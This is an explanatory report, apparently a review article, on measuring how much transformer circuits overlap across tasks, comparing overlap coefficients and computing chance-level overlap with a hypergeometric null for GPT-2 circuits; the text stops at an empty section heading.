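# Measuring how much neural network circuits overlap across tasks, and how much overlap chance would produce

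## Circuits and the first claims that tasks share them

Circuit overlap is the extent to which a neural network uses the same internal parts for two different tasks. It is studied in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does by breaking its computation into parts. Researchers choose a narrow task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small set of parts that performs the task, which they call a circuit. When the circuits for two tasks have many parts in common, researchers often conclude that the network solves both tasks by the same mechanism. Whether tasks share circuits matters because a circuit that explained only one toy task would be of little use for understanding the whole model.

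### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the networks used in current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. A head "attends" to a token when it draws information from that token's position. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for every possible next token, with higher logits for more probable tokens.

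Heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to the vector they read instead of overwriting it. The running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, carries every output forward, so a head in layer 3 can feed a head in layer 20 directly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore describes the model as a graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small part of the graph, which researchers record as a list of components or a list of edges. Components are the units that can belong to a circuit, usually heads and MLP blocks, though some studies use single neurons inside the MLP blocks.

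### From patching to a circuit

To learn whether a component matters for a task, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution and measuring how far the model's performance falls. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues got noisy results with this method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), perhaps because later components depend on the output having its usual average value. They instead replaced the output with its mean over a set of reference sentences.

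Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with the output the same component produced on another. In a test of subject–verb agreement, for example, the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but swaps in one component's output from the corrupted run. If this makes the model much less likely to predict "are", that component carried information about the subject's number. The size of the change is the component's importance score on the task.

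Patching every edge in this way takes one run of the model per edge, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, estimates all the scores together. It multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient of the loss, meaning the rate at which the model's error responds to small changes in the receiving component's input. It averages that gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, because the gradient can be flat at the clean prompt even where the full swap would have a large effect. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

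$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of those prompts, $L$ is the loss, and $m$ is the number of points, often five.

These scores are estimates, and some are poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scores from the older method, which lacks the averaging step, accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in true patching scores (R² = 0.27). EAP-IG's estimates were better, correlating above 0.8 with the true scores across the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried.

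Scores give a ranking, and a discovery threshold turns the ranking into a circuit. Researchers may keep every edge whose effect exceeds a fixed value, or a fixed number of top edges, or as many edges as it takes to reach a target performance. The usual check on the result is faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the normalised form,

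$$F = \frac{p_{\text{circuit}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each *p* is a performance score: for the circuit running alone, for the whole model on clean prompts, and for the whole model on corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reached at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

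### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

The best-known early circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small and was found by Wang and colleagues. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads and keeps 87% of the model's performance. It detects that one name occurs twice, suppresses attention to that name, and copies the other one.

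Soon after, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) made one of the first claims that tasks share a circuit. It studied the circuit GPT-2 Small uses when a prompt gives the year a war began and the model must supply a later year. When the researchers ablated everything outside this circuit, the model kept 98.8% of its performance on a reworded version of the task and 88.9% on a version about price ranges. It kept only 67.8% on a plain list of rising years, but adding one more MLP block and two more heads to the circuit raised this to 90.3%. All of these tasks require a larger two-digit number, so some sharing is expected.

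Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task with no obvious linguistic connection to it. A Colored Objects prompt lists three things, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example before the question shows that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 Small did badly at this, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all (*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, 2025). GPT-2 Medium still got only 49.6% of the 1,000 Colored Objects prompts right, though it always named one of the three listed colours. On IOI it ranked the right name above the other every time.

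They found both circuits with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that isolates the direct influence of one component on another. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers and stores all the activations. In a third run, on one of those prompts, the researcher replaces the output of a single head (the sender) with its stored output from the other prompt. The other attention heads stay frozen at their stored values, while a chosen receiver recomputes its activation. In a fourth run, the researcher inserts the receiver's new activation and measures the change in the logits. MLP blocks recompute throughout, so the method attributes effects only to heads.

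Merullo and colleagues searched backwards from the logits in stages. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits. These are "mover heads", which copy whatever they attend to into the prediction. They then looked for heads that steer the movers' attention, and finally for heads that feed those. In both tasks, the last stage led to duplicate-token and induction heads, which detect that a token has occurred before. The tasks differed in the middle stage, where three inhibition heads direct the movers away from the repeated name in IOI, while three "content gatherer" heads direct them towards the right object in Colored Objects. IOI also has an active negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

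### Twenty-five heads out of 32

To compare the two circuits, Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each patching stage. The circuits share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. In the paper's description, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. The paper does not report the size of either circuit, but these counts imply 29 heads for IOI (25 + 4) and 28 for Colored Objects (25 + 3). The counts also add up to the published total of 32 distinct heads.

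The reconstruction does not fully explain the reported count. Two per cent of 384 heads is 7.68, so three stages at eight heads each would yield at most 24 heads per task, fewer than the 25 that the tasks supposedly share. Some further stage or rule must have affected the count. The stages are also not independent. Both tasks have largely the same mover heads, so the second stage looks for heads that feed largely the same targets, which makes further overlap more likely.

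A count of shared heads also treats every head equally, whether it contributes a large share of the task or barely meets the threshold for inclusion. In Colored Objects, head 15.14 (layer 15, head 14) accounts for 28% of the logit difference between right and wrong answers, and head 16.15 for another 13%. Head 19.1, the negative mover, matters most in IOI but contributes about 1% in Colored Objects.

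The study's stronger evidence concerns the heads' function. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, roughly chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

Merullo and colleagues then tried to repair the model. The three inhibition heads are active in Colored Objects, but they don't help because they spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

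The jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones. A head that lowers whatever it attends to will improve the score if someone aims it at the mistakes. The downstream effects are stronger evidence. After the change to the inhibition heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours (by 8.7% on average) and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the IOI circuit predicts. This is good evidence that the tasks share a sub-circuit of inhibition and mover heads. But the intervention changed the four heads that the two circuits do *not* share, so it supports the idea of a reusable mechanism without showing that a 78% overlap is a sign of one.

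### Comparison tasks and larger models

For comparison, Merullo and colleagues extracted circuits for two more tasks in GPT-2 Medium: Greater-Than, which is about the years of a war, and World Capitals, which asks for the capital of a country. The overlaps were much lower, but the denominators were different. For these tasks they divided by the size of the new circuit, which includes MLP blocks that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits could not contain. The last column below leaves out the MLP blocks and always divides by the number of heads in the first-named task's circuit. Those figures were calculated for this report from the published lists of components and, for the first row, from the reconstructed size of 29.

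| Tasks compared | Published overlap | Heads only (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI with Colored Objects | 25 of 32 (78%) | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| Greater-Than with Colored Objects | 4 of 18 (22.2%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Greater-Than with IOI | 3 of 18 (16.7%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| World Capitals with both | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

IOI and Colored Objects still overlap more than the other pairs, but by a smaller margin. More than half of the heads in the World Capitals circuit are movers that also serve the other two tasks, although recalling a capital has little to do with choosing between names in a sentence. These small counts also depend on how individual heads are classified. The Greater-Than comparison lists head 14.14 as shared with Colored Objects only, but an appendix to the same paper lists it among the strongest IOI movers. Counting it as shared with IOI too would change 3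 of 18 to 4 of 18.

In a preliminary look at larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues ran only the first stage of path patching and compared the ten most important heads for each task. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 Large, but none did in GPT-2 XL. Even so, five of the ten IOI heads in XL behaved the same way on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Their explanation is that a bigger model has more ways to produce the same result, so two tasks can rely on similar functions in different heads. If so, low overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use separate mechanisms.

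They wrote that putting an exact number on the similarity of two circuits is "a very complex task" and that the criteria for circuit membership were not well defined. They had also picked Colored Objects because they had noticed that its strategy resembled IOI's. Sharing was therefore more likely in this pair, which makes the result weak evidence of how common sharing is across tasks.

The idea still gained support. In November 2023, Lan, Torr and Barez reported in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* that GPT-2 Small uses a common sub-circuit to continue series of numerals, number words and months. Removing any one of four heads from the circuits reduced performance by more than 20% on all three tasks. Merullo and colleagues presented their paper as a spotlight poster at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in May 2024.

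In newer models, the two original tasks still share circuitry, but the overlap looks smaller. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. IOI, Colored Objects and a third task about tracking objects in boxes had an average overlap of 0.27, on a scale where 1 means identical circuits, compared with a median of 0.11 over all pairs of tasks. This study compared edges, while the 2023 study compared heads, so the 0.27 is not directly comparable to the earlier 0.78. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the earlier work as proof that reuse can occur, but cautions against assuming it in a new setting.

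*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the early studies did not distinguish components two tasks share because they use the same algorithm from components every task needs. A head or MLP block that every task needs will appear in almost any pair of circuits. Others will overlap by chance, especially when the circuits are large. An overlap of 25 heads out of 32 therefore cannot count as evidence until we compare it with the overlap that would appear if the two tasks shared no mechanism.

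## Ways to measure the overlap of two circuits

The 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits is the 25 heads they share divided by the 32 heads that appear in either one. Dividing by the size of the IOI circuit, the size of the Colored Objects circuit, or the average of the two would be just as defensible, and each would give a different percentage. The result also depends on whether the researcher counts heads, the connections between them, or single neurons.

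### Four coefficients

Suppose one circuit has *a* members, another has *b*, and they share *k*, where the members are either components or edges. Intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index, divides *k* by the number of distinct members in the two circuits, *a* + *b* − *k*. The Dice coefficient divides *k* by the circuits' average size, (*a* + *b*)/2. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides *k* by the size of the smaller circuit. Recall divides *k* by the size of one named circuit, so every pair of circuits has two recalls, *k*/*a* and *k*/*b*.

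The table shows the results of these formulas for two pairs of tasks in GPT-2 Medium, based on the head counts from the previous section. We calculated the values from the lists that Merullo and colleagues published.

| Coefficient | Formula | IOI (*a* = 29) and Colored Objects (*b* = 28) | World Capitals (*a* = 7) and Colored Objects (*b* = 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | *k* / (*a* + *b* − *k*) | 25/32 = 0.78 | 4/31 = 0.13 |
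| Dice | 2*k* / (*a* + *b*) | 50/57 = 0.88 | 8/35 = 0.23 |
| IoM | *k* / min(*a*, *b*) | 25/28 = 0.89 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Recall of the first circuit | *k* / *a* | 25/29 = 0.86 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Recall of the second circuit | *k* / *b* | 25/28 = 0.89 | 4/28 = 0.14 |

The overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits is 78%, 86%, 88% or 89%, depending on which valid measure a researcher uses. These values are close because the circuits are almost the same size. The World Capitals and Colored Objects circuits share four heads, and their overlap ranges from 13% to 57% depending on the measure.

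IoU and Dice measure how similar two circuits are as wholes, since unshared members of either circuit lower both scores. They always rank pairs of circuits in the same order, because Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but Dice is higher whenever the overlap is partial. IoM measures how much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. Recall measures how much of one circuit is reused in the other, so it depends on which circuit is being divided into. For example, most of the heads for recalling capitals also belong to the Colored Objects circuit, but these shared heads make up only a seventh of that circuit.

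Comparing overlaps measured with different coefficients can mislead. Merullo and colleagues reported IoU for their main pair of tasks (78%) but recall for the comparison tasks. The main pair scores 0.86 on recall and 0.78 on IoU, while World Capitals scores 0.57 on recall and 0.13 on IoU.

The problem is smaller when researchers use circuits of the same size. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind flattery and lying, takes the same number of top heads for each task and reports the fraction shared. With equal sizes, that fraction equals the Dice coefficient, the IoM and both recalls. The IoU can still differ. For example, two equal-sized circuits that share half their members have an IoU of 0.33.

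### Why unequal sizes limit IoU

Suppose that *a* is the smaller size. The circuits can share at most *a* members, and their union has at least *b* members, because it includes the whole of the larger circuit. Therefore

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{k}{a+b-k} \le \frac{a}{b}$$

and the two sides are equal only when the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

This limit matters in practice. Hanna and colleagues chose, for each of their tasks, the smallest circuit that kept 85% of the model's performance, so the sizes varied. Subject–verb agreement needed 0.71% of the model's edges on average, and Colored Objects needed 3.00%. The IoU of two circuits with these sizes cannot exceed 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24, even if one contains the other. (The sizes are averages over five models, so the limit in any single model will differ.)

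Two circuits can therefore have a low IoU even when they share many edges. For circuits of equal size, the study's median IoU of 0.11 means that each shares 20% of its edges with the other. For circuits of the two sizes above, it would mean that 52% of the agreement circuit is also in the Colored Objects circuit (own calculation).

Switching to recall or IoM removes the limit but favours large circuits. For example, a "circuit" made of the whole model has perfect recall of every other circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that size largely determined recall in their data, with large circuits covering much of the smaller ones but being little covered by them.

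Another way to avoid the limit is to make the circuits the same size. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks using the top 2.5% of edges for each, and again using the top 5%, so every IoU could reach 1. But a fixed size adds unimportant edges to the circuit if a task needs few, and leaves out important ones if it needs many. They therefore ran a third comparison, in which each circuit was just large enough to exceed a faithfulness of 0.85. Those circuits can differ in size, so the limit applies again.

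*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example in which the limit determines the result. The paper examines how four small language models from 2024 detect mistakes in a worked sum. The mistake could be in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16") or in the sentence that states the answer ("Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). The paper identifies a circuit for each kind of mistake and compares the two.

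| Model | Shared edges | Edges in either circuit | Published IoU | Published IoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 49 | 249 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 66 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 141 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 235 | 340 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

By IoU, the circuits in Qwen-2.5-1.5B are the least alike of the four pairs. By IoM, they overlap the most. The circuit for mistakes in the equation has 245 edges and the circuit for mistakes in the answer has 53, so the IoU could not have exceeded 0.22. (The Phi-3 row contains an inconsistency: 235 shared edges out of 340 give an IoU of 0.69, not 0.80.)

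Part of the difference in size comes from how the researchers chose which edges to keep. They wrote the problem in eight different wordings, found a circuit for each, and kept the edges that recurred. For mistakes in the equation, they kept edges that appeared in at least five of the eight circuits, while for mistakes in the answer they required all eight. They chose each cut-off to balance size and faithfulness, but the stricter cut-off makes the answer circuit smaller, which lowers the maximum possible IoU.

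The high IoM seems more accurate in this case. When Bertolazzi and colleagues ran only the 49 shared edges, the model kept about 79% of its performance on mistakes in the equation and 83% on mistakes in the answer.

### Ten operations on strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) reported both IoU and IoM for a family of related tasks. They trained a transformer of about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or joining two strings. For each operation, they then trained a mask that switches individual activations on or off, rewarding masks that preserved the model's output and penalising masks that left many activations on. The activations that stayed on formed the circuit.

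Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for three operations overlapped more: reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and shifting its first symbol to the end. Their IoUs were between 0.36 and 0.42, and their IoMs were around 0.60.

The gap between the IoM of 0.60 and the IoU of 0.42 comes mostly from how the two measures are calculated. Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.42 share 59% of their members, which is an IoM of 0.59. The two figures therefore describe circuits of similar size with moderate overlap, and the higher one is not evidence that any circuit contains another.

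The circuit for copying is a better candidate for being contained in other circuits. It is the smallest, with about 13% of the activations, and Mondorf and colleagues describe it as largely embedded in the others. The largest circuit, for joining two strings in reverse order, has 39%. The IoU of these two circuits cannot exceed 0.34 (own calculation), so an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30 would be most of the maximum.

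The behaviour of the circuits also suggests containment. The circuit for repeating a string twice copied strings with 90% accuracy when it ran alone, but the copying circuit could not repeat them. IoU and IoM are both symmetric, so neither can show which circuit contains the other. High overlap also did not guarantee that one circuit could perform another's task. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had higher overlap than the remaining circuits but did worse on other tasks.

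### Heads, edges and neurons

Two circuits can use the same components but connect them differently. For example, a model might have four attention heads. In the first layer, head R detects a repeated word and head L detects the latest word. In the second layer, head C raises the logit of whatever word it receives, and head S lowers it.

- The circuit for task 1 has the edges R→C and L→S. It predicts the repeated word and avoids the latest one.
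- The circuit for task 2 has the edges R→S and L→C. It avoids the repeated word and predicts the latest one.

The circuits share all four heads but none of the four edges between heads, so their IoU is 1 over components and 0 over edges. The edge IoU depends on whether we also count the edges from the input to R and L and from C and S to the output. Both circuits need these edges, so if we count them, the circuits share four edges out of eight, and the edge IoU rises to 0.5.

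Two circuits in GPT-2 Small can also share most of their components but few of their edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that perform the same task by finding one circuit, then searching for a second with a penalty on reusing the first one's edges. For IOI, the two circuits both answered every prompt correctly. They shared 96 of 2,351 edges, an IoU of 4.1%, but their IoU over components was 64.2%. For a task about documenting computer code, the IoU was 11.0% over edges and 93.0% over components.

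The high component figures are weaker evidence of overlap than they appear, because the penalty applied only to edges and each circuit contained most of the model's components. The two IOI circuits contained 67.7% and 73.0% of the components, so they had to share at least 40.7%, which makes the minimum possible IoU 0.41 (own calculation). For the documentation task, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.77. When circuits are large, as component circuits usually are, their sizes set a minimum IoU as well as a maximum. In the study by Hanna and colleagues, component circuits took up about 25% of the model, because including a component is much like including every edge that leaves it.

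Circuits tend to overlap less when they are measured in finer units. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits made of single neurons took up about the same share of the model as component circuits, but their IoU was low for nearly all pairs of tasks. Li and Subramani also found much less overlap among neurons than among components. Two tasks may need the same MLP block but use different neurons inside it, and a comparison of components would count that block as fully shared.

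The choice of unit can also introduce technical artifacts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of one transformer that predicts the next step of a proof. In one version, training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. The two versions' ten top-scoring heads had an average IoU of 0.67, while their ten top-scoring groups of connections had an IoU of 0.16. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that the two versions use the same heads with different wiring.

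Sheng and Fu compared two versions of a model, not two tasks, and each head's score was the number of its connections. Many of the model's 1,024 heads had equal scores. The software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both versions. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap between heads fell from 0.67 to 0.03. Ties could inflate the overlap between tasks in the same way.

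### The same edge at different positions

A transformer applies the same heads and MLP blocks at every token, but an ordinary circuit doesn't specify the tokens at which an edge matters. Two tasks could rely on the same edge at different tokens, one at a person's name and the other at the last word of the sentence, and an ordinary overlap count would still include that edge.

Bertolazzi and colleagues counted each edge separately at each position, so an edge that mattered at two tokens counted twice. Their overlap is equivalent to

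$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_t |A_t \cap B_t|}{\sum_t |A_t \cup B_t|}$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the edges that each circuit uses at position *t*. Suppose that two circuits consist of the same ten edges, each used at one position, but only four of the edges act at the same position in both. The ordinary IoU is 1, while the position-specific IoU is 4/16, or 0.25.

The method requires matching positions across prompts, because the result of the sum might be the 13th token in one wording and the 16th in another. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore replaced the position numbers with labels such as "equals sign", "first digit of the result" and "first digit of the answer". This works well for variants of one task, but it would be much harder for IOI and Colored Objects, whose prompts share little beyond a final token where the model must answer.

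Researchers can also measure overlap layer by layer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, computes a separate edge IoU for each pair of sending and receiving layers. The extra overlap between tasks with the same answer format was concentrated in the middle and late layers, which a single IoU for the whole model would not have shown.

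### Weighting members by importance

None of the measures so far depends on how important each member is. Hanna and colleagues argue that an ideal measure would also ask whether the two tasks use each part to the same extent. One such measure is the weighted Jaccard index. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the importance scores of component *i* on the two tasks, with negative signs removed, then

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i, y_i)}$$

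If every score is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary IoU. Cosine similarity is an alternative that treats the two lists of scores as vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

An invented example with four components shows how much these measures can differ from a plain count. Each task's scores add up to 1, and a component belongs to a task's circuit if its score for that task is above zero.

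| Component | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| X | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Tasks 1 and 2 share two of four components, an IoU of 0.50, but both components have little weight, so the weighted Jaccard index is only 0.05 and the cosine similarity 0.01. Tasks 1 and 3 share one of four components, an IoU of 0.25, but that component has nearly all the weight in both tasks. Their weighted Jaccard index is 0.82 and their cosine similarity is 0.99, so weighting reverses which pair overlaps more.

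These measures require decisions that a plain count avoids. Scores for different tasks often come in different units. For example, Hanna and colleagues measured subject–verb agreement by differences in probability and IOI by differences in logits. To use the weighted Jaccard index, researchers must first put the scores on a common scale. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, but it multiplies scores together, so a few large ones can determine the result. Researchers must also decide whether to keep the signs of the scores. A head that helps with one task and harms another counts as shared if they remove the signs, but as a disagreement if they keep them and use cosine similarity.

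The greater difficulty is that the scores are estimates. A plain count depends only on which members pass the threshold, while a weighted measure depends on how large each score is. Suppose the estimation method gave W a score of 0.18 on task 3, a fifth of the true score of 0.90. W would still rank above Z, so the circuit would not change and its IoU with task 1 would stay at 0.25. But the weighted Jaccard index, after rescaling, would fall from 0.82 to 0.47.

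Errors of this kind appear to be why the attempts made so far have failed. In pilot experiments, Hanna and colleagues tried cosine similarity and a weighted graph edit distance, which sums the differences between two tasks' scores for every edge. Both gave very similar values for all the circuits. They think this is probably because edge attribution patching and EAP-IG put edges in roughly the right order but estimate the size of their effects poorly. Measures based on rank would use only the order.

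They also suggest a weighted recall, in which each edge of one task's circuit counts in proportion to its importance for that task. In the example, task 2's circuit contains two of task 1's three components but only 10% of their total importance, while task 3's circuit contains one component with 90% of the importance. Weighted recall uses only one task's scores, so it doesn't require a common scale across tasks, but it still relies on the estimated sizes of those scores.

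Cross-task faithfulness avoids these estimates when comparing circuits. The researcher runs one task's circuit on the other task and measures its performance directly, so missing an important edge lowers the score more than missing a minor one. But the score can be high just because the two tasks have similar answers. For example, swapping the first and last symbols of a string leaves the middle unchanged, so a circuit that only copies will get most of a long string right. Mondorf and colleagues measured how closely the copying circuit matched the full model on the swapping task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The circuit scored 0.64 over the whole output, but 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols.

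## The overlap expected when components are drawn at random

Two circuits can share heads even if their tasks have nothing in common. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads. Two independent random selections, one of 29 heads and one of 28, would usually share a couple.

Researchers work out how many heads circuits would share by chance using a null model, a rule for generating circuits that lack the sharing being tested. The simplest is the uniform null, in which every component is equally likely to be included in a circuit of a given size.

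### The hypergeometric distribution

Suppose a model has *N* components, one circuit has *a* of them and another has *b*. Mark the members of the first circuit, then draw *b* components at random from the whole model without putting any back. Each draw has a probability of *a*/*N* of hitting a marked component, so the expected number of shared components is

$$E[k] = \frac{ab}{N}$$

The actual number varies around this mean. There are $\binom{N}{b}$ ways to choose the second circuit, where $\binom{n}{r}$ is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. A second circuit that shares exactly *k* members with the first contains *k* of the *a* marked components and *b* − *k* of the *N* − *a* unmarked ones. The probability of sharing exactly *k* is therefore

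$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{a}{k}\binom{N-a}{b-k}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. It gives the same answer whichever circuit we mark first.

If a model has ten components and one circuit uses three of them, there are 120 possible second circuits of three. Of these, 35 share no components with the first, 63 share one, 21 share two, and one is identical. The mean overlap is 3 × 3/10, or 0.9 components.

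To test an observed overlap, researchers add up the probabilities of that overlap and every larger one. The sum is the upper-tail p-value:

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{\min(a,b)} P(j)$$

In the small example, an overlap of two out of three components has a p-value of 22/120, or 0.18, meaning that random picking would produce an overlap at least that large almost one time in five.

Substituting the expected count into the IoU formula gives an approximate expected IoU:

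$$E[\text{IoU}] \approx \frac{ab/N}{a+b-ab/N} = \frac{ab}{N(a+b)-ab}$$

When both circuits have *a* members, this simplifies to *a*/(2*N* − *a*). This approximation is slightly too low because each extra shared member raises the numerator of the IoU and lowers its denominator. The exact value is the sum of each possible IoU multiplied by its probability. The difference matters mainly in tiny models. For circuits of three components out of ten, the approximate value is 0.18 and the exact value is 0.20. For circuits of ten heads out of 1,024, the values are 0.0049 and 0.0052 (own calculations).

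Researchers can also estimate the expected IoU by drawing random circuits and averaging their IoU. Sheng and Fu report a random baseline of 0.00534 for sets of ten heads in a transformer with 1,024 heads. In one of their comparisons, which scored heads with a method adapted from EAP-IG, the average observed IoU was 0.00585, which is at chance level.

### What the uniform null assumes

The hypergeometric formula assumes that circuit sizes are fixed, that every component is equally likely to be included in a circuit, and that the second circuit is drawn independently of the first.

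Researchers fix circuit sizes in advance when they take, for example, the top ten heads for each task. When they aim for a target faithfulness instead, the formula still applies, but it gives the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the resulting sizes.

The least realistic assumption is that every component is equally likely to be included, because heads needed for almost every task will appear in most circuits. The uniform null therefore tends to underestimate the overlap expected by chance.

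The method used to find circuits can make the draws dependent. In the staged search used to find the IOI and Colored Objects circuits, for example, sharing mover heads at the first stage made overlap at later stages more likely.

Researchers also have to choose *N*, which should count only components that could have entered both circuits. Nine of the 18 Greater-Than components are MLP blocks, which the IOI and Colored Objects circuits could not contain. A comparison with either of those circuits should therefore use only the nine Greater-Than heads and set *N* to 384.

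### Chance levels for the GPT-2 circuits

Merullo and colleagues published counts of shared heads but not the counts expected by chance. The table below adds these for each pair of tasks, using the circuit sizes reconstructed earlier from their lists. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads (36 layers of 20), and GPT-2 XL has 1,200 (48 layers of 25). The expected counts and probabilities are this report's own calculations.

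| Tasks | Model | Heads in each circuit | Expected shared | Found | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and Colored Objects | Medium | 29 and 28 | 2.11 | 25 | 6 × 10⁻³² |
| Greater-Than and Colored Objects | Medium | 9 and 28 | 0.66 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Greater-Than and IOI | Medium | 9 and 29 | 0.68 | 3 | 0.02 |
| World Capitals and Colored Objects | Medium | 7 and 28 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.0007 |
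| IOI and Colored Objects | Large | 10 and 10 | 0.14 | 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| IOI and Colored Objects | XL | 10 and 10 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |

For the first row, the expected count is 29 × 28/384, or 2.11. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 29 heads from 384, and about 2.2 × 10¹² of them include exactly 25 of the 28 Colored Objects heads. The probability of sharing exactly 25 heads by chance is therefore about 6 × 10⁻³², and adding the probabilities of sharing 26, 27 or 28 doesn't change that figure. Uncertainty about the reconstructed sizes makes little difference, because the expected overlap would be only 4.2 heads even if each circuit had 40.

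Even the comparison tasks share more heads with Colored Objects than random picking would produce on average. Merullo and colleagues described the overlap between Greater-Than and the two main tasks as "very low", and it is low compared with 25 heads out of 32. But Greater-Than and Colored Objects share four heads, while random picking would produce an average of 0.66 and would produce four or more only about once in 450 tries. World Capitals and Colored Objects also share four, about eight times the expected number.

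The evidence for Greater-Than and IOI is weaker, with three shared heads and a probability of 0.02. If head 14.14, which the paper lists inconsistently, also counts as shared, the probability falls to 0.003.

These heads are induction heads and mover heads, which many tasks need. Comparison with the uniform null rules out random selection as the cause of these overlaps, but general-purpose heads would also produce them.

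Under the uniform null, the GPT-2 XL circuits would share no heads 92% of the time, so an overlap of zero is not evidence that the model separates the two tasks more than chance would. No result could have been, because the expected number of shared heads is only 0.08 and an overlap can't fall noticeably below that. The test can only detect an excess. One shared head would have had a p-value of 0.08, and two would have had a p-value of 0.003.

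The fall from five shared heads in GPT-2 Large to none in GPT-2 XL still needs an explanation. Less overlap is expected by chance in a larger model, but here the expected overlap fell only from 0.14 heads to 0.08, which is too little to explain a loss of five.

### Significance and the amount of overlap

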